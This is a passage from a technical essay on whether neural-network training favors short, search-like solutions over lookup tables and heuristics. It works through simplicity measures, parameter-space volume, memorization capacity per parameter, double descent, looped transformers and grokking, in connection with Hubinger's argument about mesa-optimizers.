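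A system with a rich world model may need very few extra parameters to add an objective. Carlsmith supposes that a world model contains 2<sup>50</sup> concepts, any of which could serve as a goal, so 50 bits are enough to pick one out. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion parameters. He doubts, however, that one should rely on this picture of goals as pointers.

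Wentworth relies on a third meaning, the share of parameter space that a solution takes up. This share is larger when the solution leaves more parameters idle. If two solutions use the same number of weights, one that works with rough values takes up more space than one that needs exact values.

The fourth meaning is smoothness. A function is smooth if small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. This is different from having a short description. A square wave jumps between two values, yet one line of code describes it. A gradually changing curve with no pattern is smooth, but a description has to record every bend.

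Even measures of smoothness can give different results. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) studied CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. It compared how strongly a model's output responds to gradual changes across an image with how strongly it responds to fine detail. When the researchers smoothed the functions inside one model, the ratio of these responses rose from 1.59 to 2.42. An older measure, based on how much the output varies overall, stayed at about 0.31.

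A very short program can solve the parity task, which is to decide whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s. But changing any single bit reverses the answer, so the function is as far from smooth as it could be. The transformers that Shaw and colleagues trained from random weights failed to generalize on this task. One possible explanation is that training favored smooth functions over short programs.

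Search can resemble parity in this respect. Closing a single passage in a maze can reverse the best first move. A network biased toward smooth functions might therefore learn heuristics that are usually right, even though an exact path-finder would be a shorter program.

### Why random weights give simple functions

The volume argument explains how training could favor simple functions without measuring simplicity. Suppose we draw all of a network's weights at random many times and record which function the network computes each time. The fraction of draws that produce a function *f* is its probability *P*(*f*), which is also its share of the parameter space.

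Some functions turn up much more often than others because many settings produce them. A network that answers "no" to everything will usually keep doing so if its weights change a little, whereas an irregular function needs many weights to fit together. Training starts from a random draw and adjusts the weights until the network fits the data. If it reaches the settings that fit roughly in proportion to the space they take up, the probability that it finds *f*, given a training set *S* that *f* fits, is

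$$P(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{\sum_{g \text{ fits } S} P(g)}$$

The data rule out the functions that make errors, and the shares decide among the rest.

A coding argument links these shares to description length. Someone who knows how the weights are drawn can give short codewords to common functions and long ones to rare functions, so that *f* takes about −log₂ *P*(*f*) bits. The shortest program for *f* can't be much longer than that, which gives

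$$P(f) \le 2^{-K(f)+c}$$

where *K*(*f*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of *f* and *c* covers the description of the network and the random draw. Carlsmith suspects that this result is nearly empty, because the same reasoning works for any distribution over parameters. It is also only an upper limit. It prevents complex functions from being common but doesn't require simple ones to be.

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) measured how often random weights produce each function in a small network. The network had seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, possible functions, and the network can compute almost all of them. The researchers drew random weights up to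 ten billion times. If every function were equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice.

A few functions appeared very often. Valle Pérez and colleagues fitted a curve to their counts, and it predicts that the most common function appears in about one draw in 89. Extended to all the functions, the curve implies that their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, although the sample could show only the first ten or so directly. The common functions all had low *Lempel–Ziv complexity*, a measure based on how far a standard compression method can shorten a function's list of 128 outputs.

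This does not follow from the coding argument alone, because describing the network takes more than 128 bits, and 128 bits are enough to list the outputs of any of these functions.

They also checked the assumption about training on one target function. Two variants of gradient descent found individual functions about as often as the estimated shares predicted, with some scatter. They could not test plain gradient descent because it never fitted the training data completely on this task.

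### How strong the bias is

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks generalize well because of their bias toward simple functions. They varied the strength of this bias in a ten-layer network with the same seven inputs by changing the spread of its initial weights. In this type of network, a wider spread weakens the bias. They trained the network on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested it on the other 64.

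With a narrow spread, the network generalized well when the target function was simple. With a wide spread, it did much worse. A learner that picked at random among the 2<sup>64</sup> functions that fit the training data did no better than chance. All three did badly on very complex targets.

The effect is large because complex functions are so numerous. There are about 2<sup>*K*</sup> functions of complexity *K*, so each extra bit doubles their number. In the narrow-spread network, each extra bit also roughly halves a function's probability. The two effects cancel, and every level of complexity gets a similar total share. If the probability instead fell as 2<sup>−α*K*</sup>, all the functions of complexity *K* together would get a share proportional to

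$$2^K \times 2^{-\alpha K} = 2^{(1-\alpha)K}$$

With α = 0.9, functions 100 bits more complex would together be about a thousand times as likely as the simpler group. In the wide-spread network, the simplest functions were still about 10<sup>25</sup> times as likely as the average function, but complex functions dominated because there were so many of them.

Mingard and colleagues also trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and on 5,000 small photographs. These networks were too large for the full calculation, but they too generalized worse when the initial weights had a wider spread. The researchers think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 is probably due to biases from the optimizer, in addition to the bias in the random starting weights.

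Halving the probability for each extra bit is a strong bias. If it held for policies thousands of bits long, and for the kind of brevity that search has, a policy 50 bits shorter than another would be about 10<sup>15</sup> times as likely. But Lempel–Ziv complexity measures a different kind of brevity, since it mainly detects repeated stretches. Lempel–Ziv compression could shorten the long runs of equal entries in the maze table, but it would not detect that a 4,000-bit path-finder generates the whole table.

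Valle Pérez and colleagues found that a function's probability also correlates with the length of its shortest logical formula and with how sensitive its output is to input changes. A logical formula has no loops, and low sensitivity is a form of smoothness. The common functions were therefore repetitive, easy to write as formulas and fairly smooth. These experiments can't show which of these properties makes a function more probable, and they give little reason to expect networks to favor functions whose descriptions are short only because they use a loop or a search.

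*P*(*f*) also adds up all the settings that compute *f*, whether by search, heuristics or stored answers. A bias toward search would mean that settings that use search make up most of that total. Nobody has measured this, and the distinction probably doesn't matter much for a function with only 128 possible inputs.

### A network in which no function has an advantage

The volume argument fails for the single-matrix network from the discussion of Vendrov's essay, because any change to its weights changes the function. A 100-by-100 matrix has 10,000 weights, or 80,000 bits at eight bits each, and each function gets exactly one of the 2<sup>80,000</sup> settings. The matrix that returns its input unchanged has a very short description, with ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Yet it gets only one setting, the same as any particular matrix of random numbers, which has no description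 shorter than the list of its entries.

Grouping similar matrices together creates very little pressure toward short descriptions. One could call a matrix simpler if it discards information by giving the same output for different inputs, but a random matrix almost never does this. The participant who proposed the example concluded that the pressure is infinitesimal.

The counterexample is consistent with the results on small networks. The result from Valle Pérez and colleagues requires that many settings can produce the same function, because otherwise each function would have the same share of the settings. A single matrix doesn't meet this condition. The participant thought that large networks generalize because gradient descent finds functions with a low *norm*, a measure of size that often has more to do with smoothness than with brevity.

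### Short solutions that need exact weights

A short solution can also take up very little of weight space if its weights have to be exact. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) started from small networks that already solved a task perfectly and tested whether further training kept the solution. In one task, the network reads strings such as *aaabbb*, with equal numbers of *a*'s and *b*'s, and has to give the exact probability of each possible next symbol. The perfect network took 139 bits to describe, counting its units, connections and weights. Each weight is written as a fraction, so 1/10 takes fewer bits than the smaller weight 1,117/50,000.

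An evolutionary procedure that minimized total description length kept the network at 139 bits. When the procedure used two common penalties on large weights instead, it replaced the network with ones of 460 and 600 bits. These fitted the training strings slightly better but predicted the full range of strings less well. Gradient descent can't minimize this description length directly, because the measure changes in jumps. It also drifted away from the perfect solution under the usual objectives on all three tasks where Abudy and colleagues could apply it. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) had already shown for one such language that the correct solution is not an optimum of the usual objectives.

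This doesn't contradict the evidence for the volume argument. Valle Pérez and Mingard studied yes-or-no outputs, where many weight settings give the same answers. Far fewer settings give exact probabilities, since almost any change to a relevant weight makes them inexact. Search may be closer to the yes-or-no case, because it can tolerate some error in its scores as long as the best action still ranks first. But small errors may accumulate if a search runs for many steps.

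### Simple as quickly learned

A definition of simplicity based on the learner itself predicts training better. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it minimized a two-part code. With *N* training examples, a solution costs

$$L + N \times D$$

where *L* is its description length and *D* is the number of bits per example lost to imperfect predictions. A more accurate solution with a longer description becomes the cheaper one when

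$$N > \frac{L_{\text{long}} - L_{\text{short}}}{D_{\text{short}} - D_{\text{long}}}$$

Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, where the network had to tell whether a digit was above or below 5. The digit's color also gave a clue, which was easy to learn but unreliable. In other versions a watermark gave a better clue, but using it meant memorizing arbitrary patterns. They calculated how many examples the network should need before it switched from one clue to another. They then trained networks on data sets of different sizes and shuffled each clue in turn to see which one the networks relied on. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

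Marty and colleagues estimate *L* from how quickly a network learns. They add up the extra prediction error the network makes before settling on a solution, so a solution that takes few examples to learn counts as short. A solution that can be written in a few lines of Python may be long by this measure.

The same formula could apply to search. Suppose that search takes 10,000 more bits to encode in a network than a set of heuristics, but saves a hundredth of a bit per decision. Training should then switch to search after about a million decisions, when its greater accuracy makes up for its greater length. The theory can't yet predict where search will appear, because finding the true figures would require training a network to search and measuring how many examples it needed.

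What a network learns quickly also depends on what it can already do. *Meta-training* uses many small learning tasks to adjust a network's starting weights so that it can learn later tasks from fewer examples. *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) used 5,000 artificial languages to test whether meta-training on mostly simple tasks gives a network a general bias toward simple solutions, as earlier researchers believed. Networks meta-trained mostly on languages with short descriptions later learned new languages about as well as those meta-trained mostly on languages with longer descriptions, and both groups did much better than networks without meta-training.

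Practice on a single language could help just as much if the language required counting, as in strings with equal numbers of *a*'s, *b*'s and *c*'s. Languages that didn't require counting helped little. A different type of network, which can't form counters, gained nothing from the practice. Goodale and colleagues conclude that meta-training had taught useful mechanisms rather than a preference for simplicity, though they did not look inside the networks to check for counters.

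A counter in a network's starting weights shortens every solution that uses counting, much as a built-in command in a programming language shortens programs that use it. Similarly, a network that had already learned to compare options and keep the best one might learn to search on a new task quite easily, while a network that started from random weights would have to learn those abilities first. Large language models start most of their later training with many mechanisms already learned, so results from small networks with random starting weights may understate how easily large language models could learn to search.

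### The cost of a loop

Search programs are short largely because they repeat themselves. A programmer writes the instructions for generating and scoring a candidate once, and the computer runs them as often as necessary. A plain feedforward network, which passes information through its layers once, uses each weight only once per input. To repeat a step it needs another copy of the step in a later layer. If one step takes *s* bits and everything else takes *r*, a search with *k* steps in sequence has length

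$$L_{\text{loop}} = s + r \qquad\text{or}\qquad L_{\text{unrolled}} = k s + r$$

depending on whether the steps can share their weights.

In the maze example, the search program and its map took about 4,000 bits. Suppose that 3,000 of those bits describe one round of extending the partial routes, and that reaching the target takes 100 rounds. If the program repeats the round in a loop, it still takes 4,000 bits. Writing the round out 100 times takes 300,000 bits, nearly as many as the full lookup table and more than twenty times as many as the compressed one.

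The unrolled network still has low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program could print the same layer a hundred times. But gradient descent doesn't copy weights from one layer to another, so each copy has to develop from its own errors. The unrolled network also takes up a smaller share of parameter space than a network that shares one layer's weights across all the steps. If one step needs 1,000 weights, each within a particular sixteenth of its range, the shared version takes up 2<sup>−4,000</sup> of the space and the unrolled version 2<sup>−400,000</sup>.

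Some loops have shortcuts. Once a network has worked out where every two-step route leads, it can join pairs of them into four-step routes, then eight-step routes, and so on. Seven rounds cover more than 100 steps. If each round took 3,000 bits, the search would take about 21,000 bits plus the map, which is much shorter than without the shortcut but still longer than the compressed table. The network would also have to keep track of routes between many pairs of cells at once.

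A transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text, so it could score many candidates side by side without separate weights for each. Looking further ahead takes more weights, because each round needs the results of the last and so has to run in a later layer, which has its own weights. A recurrent network applies the same weights at each time step, so it needs to store the loop only once. The same is true of a language model that searches through written reasoning, since it reuses all its weights for every new token.

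Shaw and colleagues prove a general version of the same comparison. For a program *z* of |*z*| bits that needs *R<sub>s</sub>* cells of memory, they show how to build a transformer whose description length is at most about |*z*| + log *R<sub>s</sub>* bits. This requires sharing weights across all layers and using two methods to compress them. Without the sharing, their bound has an additional term proportional to the program's running time.

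### Looped transformers

Engineers can give a transformer a loop by running the same block of layers several times. This changes both the length of its description and how it learns. *DeepLoop* (2026) explains that a shared weight receives the sum of the training signals from every pass. If those signals agree, a correction that helps one pass helps them all, but each update also has a larger effect and can make training unstable.

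The results so far fit the idea that repeated computation needs fewer parameters when passes share weights. An experiment by Saunshi and colleagues (2025), described in *Looped Transformers* (2026), compared a model with 24 separate layers to one that ran a block of 12 layers twice. Despite having half as many distinct layers, the looped model did better on mathematical word problems, but not at predicting ordinary text. According to *Tying the Loop* (2026), the same researchers' central claim is that many reasoning problems require depth but not necessarily more parameters. It also reports that looping doesn't let a model store more facts per parameter, though it can help the model combine them. Earlier work cited in *Looped World Models* (2026) found that looped transformers could match standard ones at learning from examples in their input, using less than a tenth of the parameters.

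The benefit of sharing weights depends on the task. *Loo-P beyond Language* (2026) compared looped and ordinary models that used the same amount of computation. Sharing weights reduced performance little or not at all on vision tasks, but the looped models remained worse at language. Language may need many different operations or a large store of facts, which repeating the same layers does not provide.

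A transformer that runs the same layers repeatedly doesn't necessarily learn an algorithm that repeats the same step. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) trained transformers to follow eight arrows from a starting point and name the point they reached. One model ran a two-layer block eight times, which would allow one arrow per pass. Another ran its block only six times, so it could not have solved the task at one arrow per pass. The researchers read out the models' answers after each pass and found that the models reached the same final answer in different ways. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) points out that some looped models select different groups of weights on each pass, so they need not repeat the same operation.

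These experiments test whether networks can learn repeated computation, which is only one part of search. In the arrow task, each point leads to only one other, so there are no alternatives to compare. Solving word problems may involve trying alternatives, but we can't tell from a score whether the model did. The strongest measurement of simplicity bias, in which probability halves with each extra bit, comes from functions with 128 inputs that involve no search. None of these experiments shows that the bias favors search over heuristics that perform equally well.

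Researchers could test this directly by training looped and ordinary networks on mazes, with the same number of layer applications, and then checking whether each network compares candidate routes internally. If unrolling a search across separate layers makes it harder to learn, looped networks should more often learn to search, and the difference should grow with the number of steps the search needs.

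## Whether large networks run short of parameters

The argument that limited size favors search assumes that the network is too small to store alternatives such as a lookup table. But modern networks have billions of parameters and might memorize their training data, which would remove the pressure to find anything shorter. Whether this objection holds depends on a network's *capacity*, which is how much information it can store in its parameters, and on how much information its training data contain.

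### Measuring capacity

Researchers measure a network's capacity by training it on data with no pattern, which it can predict well only by memorizing. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. After training, they calculated how many bits it would take to describe the sequences using the trained network. The reduction from the original total is the amount the network has stored.

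As the researchers added sequences, the amount the network stored rose and then leveled off. A network with 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 sequences. Across networks of different sizes, the ceiling was about 3.6 bits per parameter, though each parameter took up 16 bits of memory. Doubling this to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision added no capacity. These figures are lower bounds, since gradient descent may miss parameter values that store more.

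Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had earlier arrived at about 2 bits per parameter by counting facts. They generated short biographies of up to 20 million invented people, giving each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They picked these at random, so each person's details contain about 47.6 bits. For a million people, recording which of 160 million possible names are in use adds about 7 bits per person. The total is about 55 million bits, and at 2 bits per parameter a network needs about 27 million parameters to learn them.

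The capacity of 2 bits per parameter held for networks of many shapes, but only if each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

The two estimates differ partly because they count different things. In the experiment with random sequences, everything the network had to learn counted toward the total. A network trained on biographies also has to learn how English sentences express a birth date or an employer, and Allen-Zhu and Li don't count that. Morris and colleagues also trained for much longer. In their setup, the 6.86-million-parameter network would train more than 50,000 times on a dataset just large enough to fill it.

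Longer training is probably not the whole explanation. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) showed networks each fact up to 40,000 times and still measured only 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on all but their smallest datasets. Their test was stricter than that of Morris and colleagues, because they looked for the smallest network that got every fact right and gave no credit for partial knowledge. Basareh and colleagues also report that capacity grows exponentially with a network's width, but that result leaves out the table that holds a list of numbers for each token, and this table made up 99 percent of the parameters in their largest experiment.

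Two other measurements come from more specialized settings. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a trained model. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained two-layer transformers to give random answers to short equations.

| Source | What the network had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | random sequences | 3.5 to 3.8 |
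| Allen-Zhu and Li | facts in biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | facts in biographies, 100 exposures | 1 |
| Basareh and colleagues | random facts, all correct | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | random sequences, in an adapter | at least 2.0 |
| Song and Ye | random answers | 0.8 |

The estimates thus differ by a factor of about five, which turns out to be small compared with the differences between training setups.

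### Comparing capacity with training data

Suppose a network has *P* parameters that store *c* bits each, and trains on *N* examples that each contribute *h* bits of new information. Parameters are scarce when the ratio

$$\frac{N \times h}{P \times c}$$

is well above 1.

Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens. If each token adds three bits that the preceding text doesn't already determine, the training data contain 45 trillion bits, about 1,600 times the capacity. At 2 bits per parameter the ratio would be about 2,800, so the disagreement over capacity doesn't affect the conclusion. Even if the three-bit assumption were a hundred times too high, the data would still far exceed the capacity.

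Suppose engineers train the same network on the 20 by 20 maze. The full lookup table takes 319,200 bits, so the network has room for 90,000 copies of it. A network with 90,000 parameters could hold the table once. Longer training doesn't change this, because repeated pairs of cells add no information. A large network in a small environment therefore has no shortage of parameters, and the objection is correct in that case.

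Reinforcement learning, in which a language model learns from rewards for its attempts at a task, also requires the model to store little information. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that such training provides about one bit per attempt, because the reward indicates little more than whether the attempt succeeded. In one of its experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, which provided about 320,000 bits. An adapter with 3 million parameters learned as much from these attempts as the full model with 8 billion. By the same estimate, the training run of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero provided only 5.3 million bits.

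Hubinger expected systems that learn to act over many steps to search more than systems that predict text. But the argument from limited size is weaker when a large language model learns to act through reinforcement learning, because that stage of training adds far too little information to fill the network. If the model searches afterward, a lack of room during that stage is unlikely to be the reason.

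The ratio is also much lower for the largest language models than for the 8-billion-parameter one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts GPT-4 at about a trillion parameters and ten trillion training tokens. It concludes that the model can store about three bits per token, but this counts the full size of the weights in memory, about 30 bits per parameter. At the measured 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can store only about a third of a bit per token. Thinking Machines says today's leading models have upwards of a trillion parameters and are trained on tens of trillions of tokens.

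| Network and training data | Information in the data (bits) | Capacity (bits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 45 trillion | 29 billion | 1,600 |
| 1 trillion parameters, 30 trillion tokens | 90 trillion | 3.6 trillion | 25 |
| GPT-4 (estimated size) | 30 trillion | 3.6 trillion | 8 |
| 8 billion parameters, one maze | 319,200 | 29 billion | 1/90,000 |
| 8 billion parameters, 320,000 rewarded attempts | 320,000 | 29 billion | 1/90,000 |

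These capacities are based on all of a model's parameters, although many large models are *mixtures of experts*, which use only some of their weights for each token. Including all the parameters seems reasonable, since Allen-Zhu and Li found that an ordinary network stored only 1.3 times as much as a mixture of 32 experts with the same total size.

The largest language models probably can't hold everything in their training data, but they are much closer to being able to than the 8-billion-parameter model is. If nine-tenths of GPT-4's training text repeated information found elsewhere in it, the ratio would fall below 1.

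### Whether training uses up the room

A network can train on far more data than it could store and still not fill its parameters. Language models read most text only a few times, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li needed 1,000 exposures to reach 2 bits per parameter. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) described *compute-optimal* language models in about one bit per parameter. A model is compute-optimal when its developers have balanced its size against the amount of training data to get the best result from a fixed computing budget. At one bit per parameter, a model uses less than a third of the capacity Morris and colleagues measured. The 8-billion-parameter model was trained on far more data for its size than a compute-optimal one, so it may use more of its capacity.

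Some experiments nevertheless show networks behaving differently as data exceed their capacity. Morris and colleagues trained networks on real text. Those trained on small datasets memorized individual passages and could complete every 64-token training passage from its first 32 tokens. Those trained on much larger datasets completed training passages hardly more often than unseen ones, so nearly all their successes came from general knowledge of the language. Morris and colleagues suggest that a network that runs out of capacity is "forced to share information between datapoints".

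Limited capacity can also affect a network well before it is full. Song and Ye found that a network takes longer to memorize random answers when they fill a larger fraction of its capacity. Their fitted curve gives about 37 passes through the data when the answers fill a tenth of the capacity, and about 3,100 when they fill half. This slowdown gives a general rule time to develop first.

Song and Ye observed this when they trained similar networks on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. With a clock of 113 hours, memorizing the training examples takes about 43,000 bits, or 55,000 parameters at the capacity they measured. Networks somewhat larger than that could have memorized all the examples, but they learned to divide correctly without memorizing first. Memorization consistently came first only in still larger networks, which learned the general rule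 later, a delay known as *grokking*.

Thinking Machines also saw a gradual effect. Small adapters learned as quickly as large ones at first, then fell behind at a point that depended on their size. They kept improving, but each further improvement took more training.

Data irrelevant to a task can also take up room. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed biographies with seven times as much text about people who each appeared too rarely to be worth learning. After 100 exposures, the networks had stored about a twentieth as much useful information as networks trained without this junk. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the shortfall to a factor of two. A model trained on a mixture of web pages may therefore run short of usable room long before its parameters hold as many bits as they could.

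### Double descent and simpler large networks

Hubinger answers the objection differently. He argues that pressure toward simple solutions can persist when a network has more parameters than it needs, because the extra parameters make more solutions available to training. His main evidence is *double descent*.

Classical statistics predicts that as a model grows, its error on new data first falls, because the model captures more of the real pattern, and then rises, because it starts to fit the noise in its training data. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* shows that the error can then fall a second time as the model keeps growing. The error peaks at the *interpolation threshold*, where the model is just large enough to fit the training data. Wrong labels in that data make the peak higher.

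Curve fitting can illustrate the usual explanation. Only one parabola passes through three points (unless they lie on a straight line), so someone who must fit a parabola has to use that one, even if noise in the points makes it swing wildly. Infinitely many cubic curves pass through the same points, so one can pick the gentlest. The cubics include the parabola as a special case, so the simplest cubic that fits is never more complicated than the parabola. In *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”*, Hubinger describes networks in much the same way. Near the threshold, gradient descent has to take almost the only solution that fits. Past it, many solutions fit equally well, and the biases of the training process determine which one it finds.

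*Inductive biases stick around* (evhub, 2019) argues that if inductive biases roughly favor simplicity, then among networks that fit their training data perfectly, the larger ones are simpler. Mesa-optimizers are "simple, compressed policies", so the case for expecting them doesn't disappear as networks grow. "Simpler" here means that a larger network would have less "essential complexity" if one could somehow leave out the noise in its weights. Evhub doesn't claim that the full list of weights has a shorter description, because that list includes a lot of noise.

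Later work supports the claim that larger networks can be simpler. *Requential Coding* measures a network's description length in a way that leaves out much of the noise. One network, the student, generates possible training examples, and another, the teacher, picks the ones the student trains on. Anyone with the untrained student and the list of picks can repeat the training and get the same network, so the length of the list is a description length for that network. A pick takes few bits when the two networks already make similar predictions. By this measure, larger models had much shorter descriptions than smaller ones with the same prediction error.

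But this measure, like the one Marty and colleagues used, counts whatever a network learns easily as short. Larger networks typically need fewer examples to reach a given level of performance, so the teacher has less to convey. Nobody has shown that search is short in this sense.

*Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) used another measure, *effective dimensionality*, roughly the number of directions in parameter space that the training data determine. This number falls as networks grow past the interpolation threshold. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) likewise found that bigger networks don't necessarily compute more complex functions on new examples. These results fit Wentworth's claim that compact solutions leave more parameters free, but they don't show what kind of solution the networks found.

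### Doubts about double descent

Double descent is weaker support than these measurements. A commenter under Hubinger's post noted that it disappears if engineers stop training once the error on held-out data stops improving, as they usually do. Hubinger agreed, but thought it still showed that bigger models have better biases, as well as more room for data. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) add that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size, and attribute this partly to regularization.

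The cause of the peak is also disputed. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, trained networks on small photographs with random labels, so that nobody could do better than guess among the ten classes. Near the threshold, the networks made confident wrong predictions and had an average loss of 8.66, compared with 2.30 for uniform guessing. The researchers then averaged the predictions of many networks, sampled so that those that fitted the data well and had small weights counted for more. The averaged predictions had a loss of 2.30 and no peak. Much of the peak therefore seems to come from relying on a single trained network. This doesn't refute Hubinger's account, since the average also relies on a preference for small weights, but the second descent could occur partly because this overconfidence disappears.

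Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether the argument would matter for powerful systems even if it were right. He expected such systems to be "severely underparameterized", with too few parameters to fit all their data, whereas Hubinger's claim is about networks that fit their data perfectly. The ratios above support Shah's expectation for language models in their main stage of training. Shah didn't think this ruled out mesa-optimizers, because he wrote that humans are underparameterized too and should count as mesa-optimizers.

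Hubinger therefore argues from limited room below the threshold and from a wide choice of solutions above it, but neither argument shows that the resulting policy performs search.

### What a shortage of parameters favors

John Maxwell, also commenting on Hubinger's post, argued that mesa-optimizers and the functions that gradient descent finds could both be compressible without overlapping, just as cats and dogs are both mammals. He also suggested that a network could learn a function that a general method could compress, without containing that method. There would then be no reason to expect the network to apply the method in a new situation.

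Double descent doesn't show that larger networks learn to search, because it also occurs in models that can't search. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) describes it in linear models, which only multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, so any simplicity the larger ones gain can't come from learning a search program.

Experiments on capacity show how a network can save parameters without searching. Basareh and colleagues tested networks on two datasets of facts with patterns. In one, every relation was symmetric, so that if Ann is Bob's sibling, Bob is also Ann's. In the other, one relation in three followed from the other two, as "grandmother" follows from "mother" and "parent". Storing half of the facts is enough in the first dataset, and two-thirds in the second. Networks learned both datasets with fewer parameters than they needed for the same number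 of random facts. To use these patterns, a network has to swap two names or follow two links, neither of which requires comparing candidates.

The networks needed fewer parameters for the patterned facts than for the random ones only when the researchers tuned the training process thoroughly. When they adjusted just the learning rate and the number of examples per step, the networks needed as many parameters for both. A shorter solution that would fit in a smaller network existed, but training didn't produce it.

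When parameters are scarce, everything a network learns competes for the same capacity. The 4,000-bit path-finder for the maze uses as much as the details of 84 of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people. If the network has to write out the search layer by layer, the search takes 300,000 bits, or the details of about 6,300 people. If training uses each bit where it reduces errors most, the network will learn the search when it improves predictions more than those facts would. The same is true of every heuristic, but one that takes 50 bits has to be useful far less often to justify its space. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store the details of more than 300 million people, so it could hold both the longer version of the search and a vast number of heuristics.

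## When training pressure turns memorization into a general rule

A network large enough to hold both a lookup table and a general rule could end up with either. To find out which remains after training, researchers can choose a task whose rule they know and test the network on examples it never trained on. These experiments come closest to the selection effect in the compression argument, although a rule that replaces a table need not be a search.

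### Grokking on modular arithmetic

The delay between memorizing the training data and learning the general rule is called grokking, and Power, Burda and colleagues first described it in *Grokking* (2022). The usual test is addition on a 113-hour clock, where 100 + 20 = 7 and there are 12,769 possible sums. Researchers train a network on some of the sums and test it on the rest. The network soon gets every training sum right but does no better than chance on the others. If training continues long enough, test accuracy climbs to nearly 100 percent. Power and colleagues found that smaller training sets require more training before this happens.

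Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the rule that such a network learns. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers means adding two rotations. The network can do this with multiplication and subtraction because

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

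where θ<sub>*a*</sub> and θ<sub>*b*</sub> are the angles for the two numbers. Nanda and colleagues also found that the change inside the network is gradual. The network first memorizes, then slowly builds the rotation method alongside the memorized answers, and finally clears the memorized answers away.

Multiplication on the same kind of clock also has a short rule. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), networks use logarithms to turn it into addition. On a clock with seven hours, 2 is 3<sup>2</sup> and 6 is 3<sup>3</sup>, so adding the exponents gives their product, 3<sup>5</sup>, which is 5. With 113 hours, this method combines addition with a lookup table of 112 logarithms, one for each nonzero number, whereas a full multiplication table needs 12,544 products.

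Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, speeds up the change from memorization to a general rule. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) found that almost no transformers, in tests of models with up to 85 million parameters, learned the rule when weight decay was below about 0.016. Raising it from 0.1 to 2.0 cut the time to learn the rule from 1,090 passes through the data to 83, but at 10 the networks stopped working. The amount of data matters even more. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) trained plain networks in 384 configurations and fitted a formula to the results. By that formula, doubling the data makes the rule appear about four times as fast, doubling the weight decay about 1.6 times as fast, and doubling the network's width only 1.2 times as fast.

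### The cost of a rule and the cost of memorizing

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) offers a theory of why data matters so much. In this theory, a memorizing circuit and a rule circuit compete inside the network. Even after both give the right training answers, greater confidence still lowers the training loss. Greater confidence usually requires larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. A circuit is *efficient* if it produces confident answers with small weights, and training gradually strengthens the more efficient circuit and weakens the other. Generalization is delayed because the rule circuit takes longer to learn.

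The rule costs the same however many examples there are, because it already gives the right answer for each new one. Memorizing costs more with every example. Suppose that the rule needs 3,000 units of weight to reach a certain confidence, and that memorizing needs 2.5 units per example:

| Training sums | Cost of memorizing | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,250 | 3,000 |
| 1,200 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
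| 5,000 | 12,500 | 3,000 |

The two penalties are equal at 1,200 sums, the *critical dataset size* in this example. Doubling the weight decay doubles the penalty on both circuits, so the critical size stays at 1,200.

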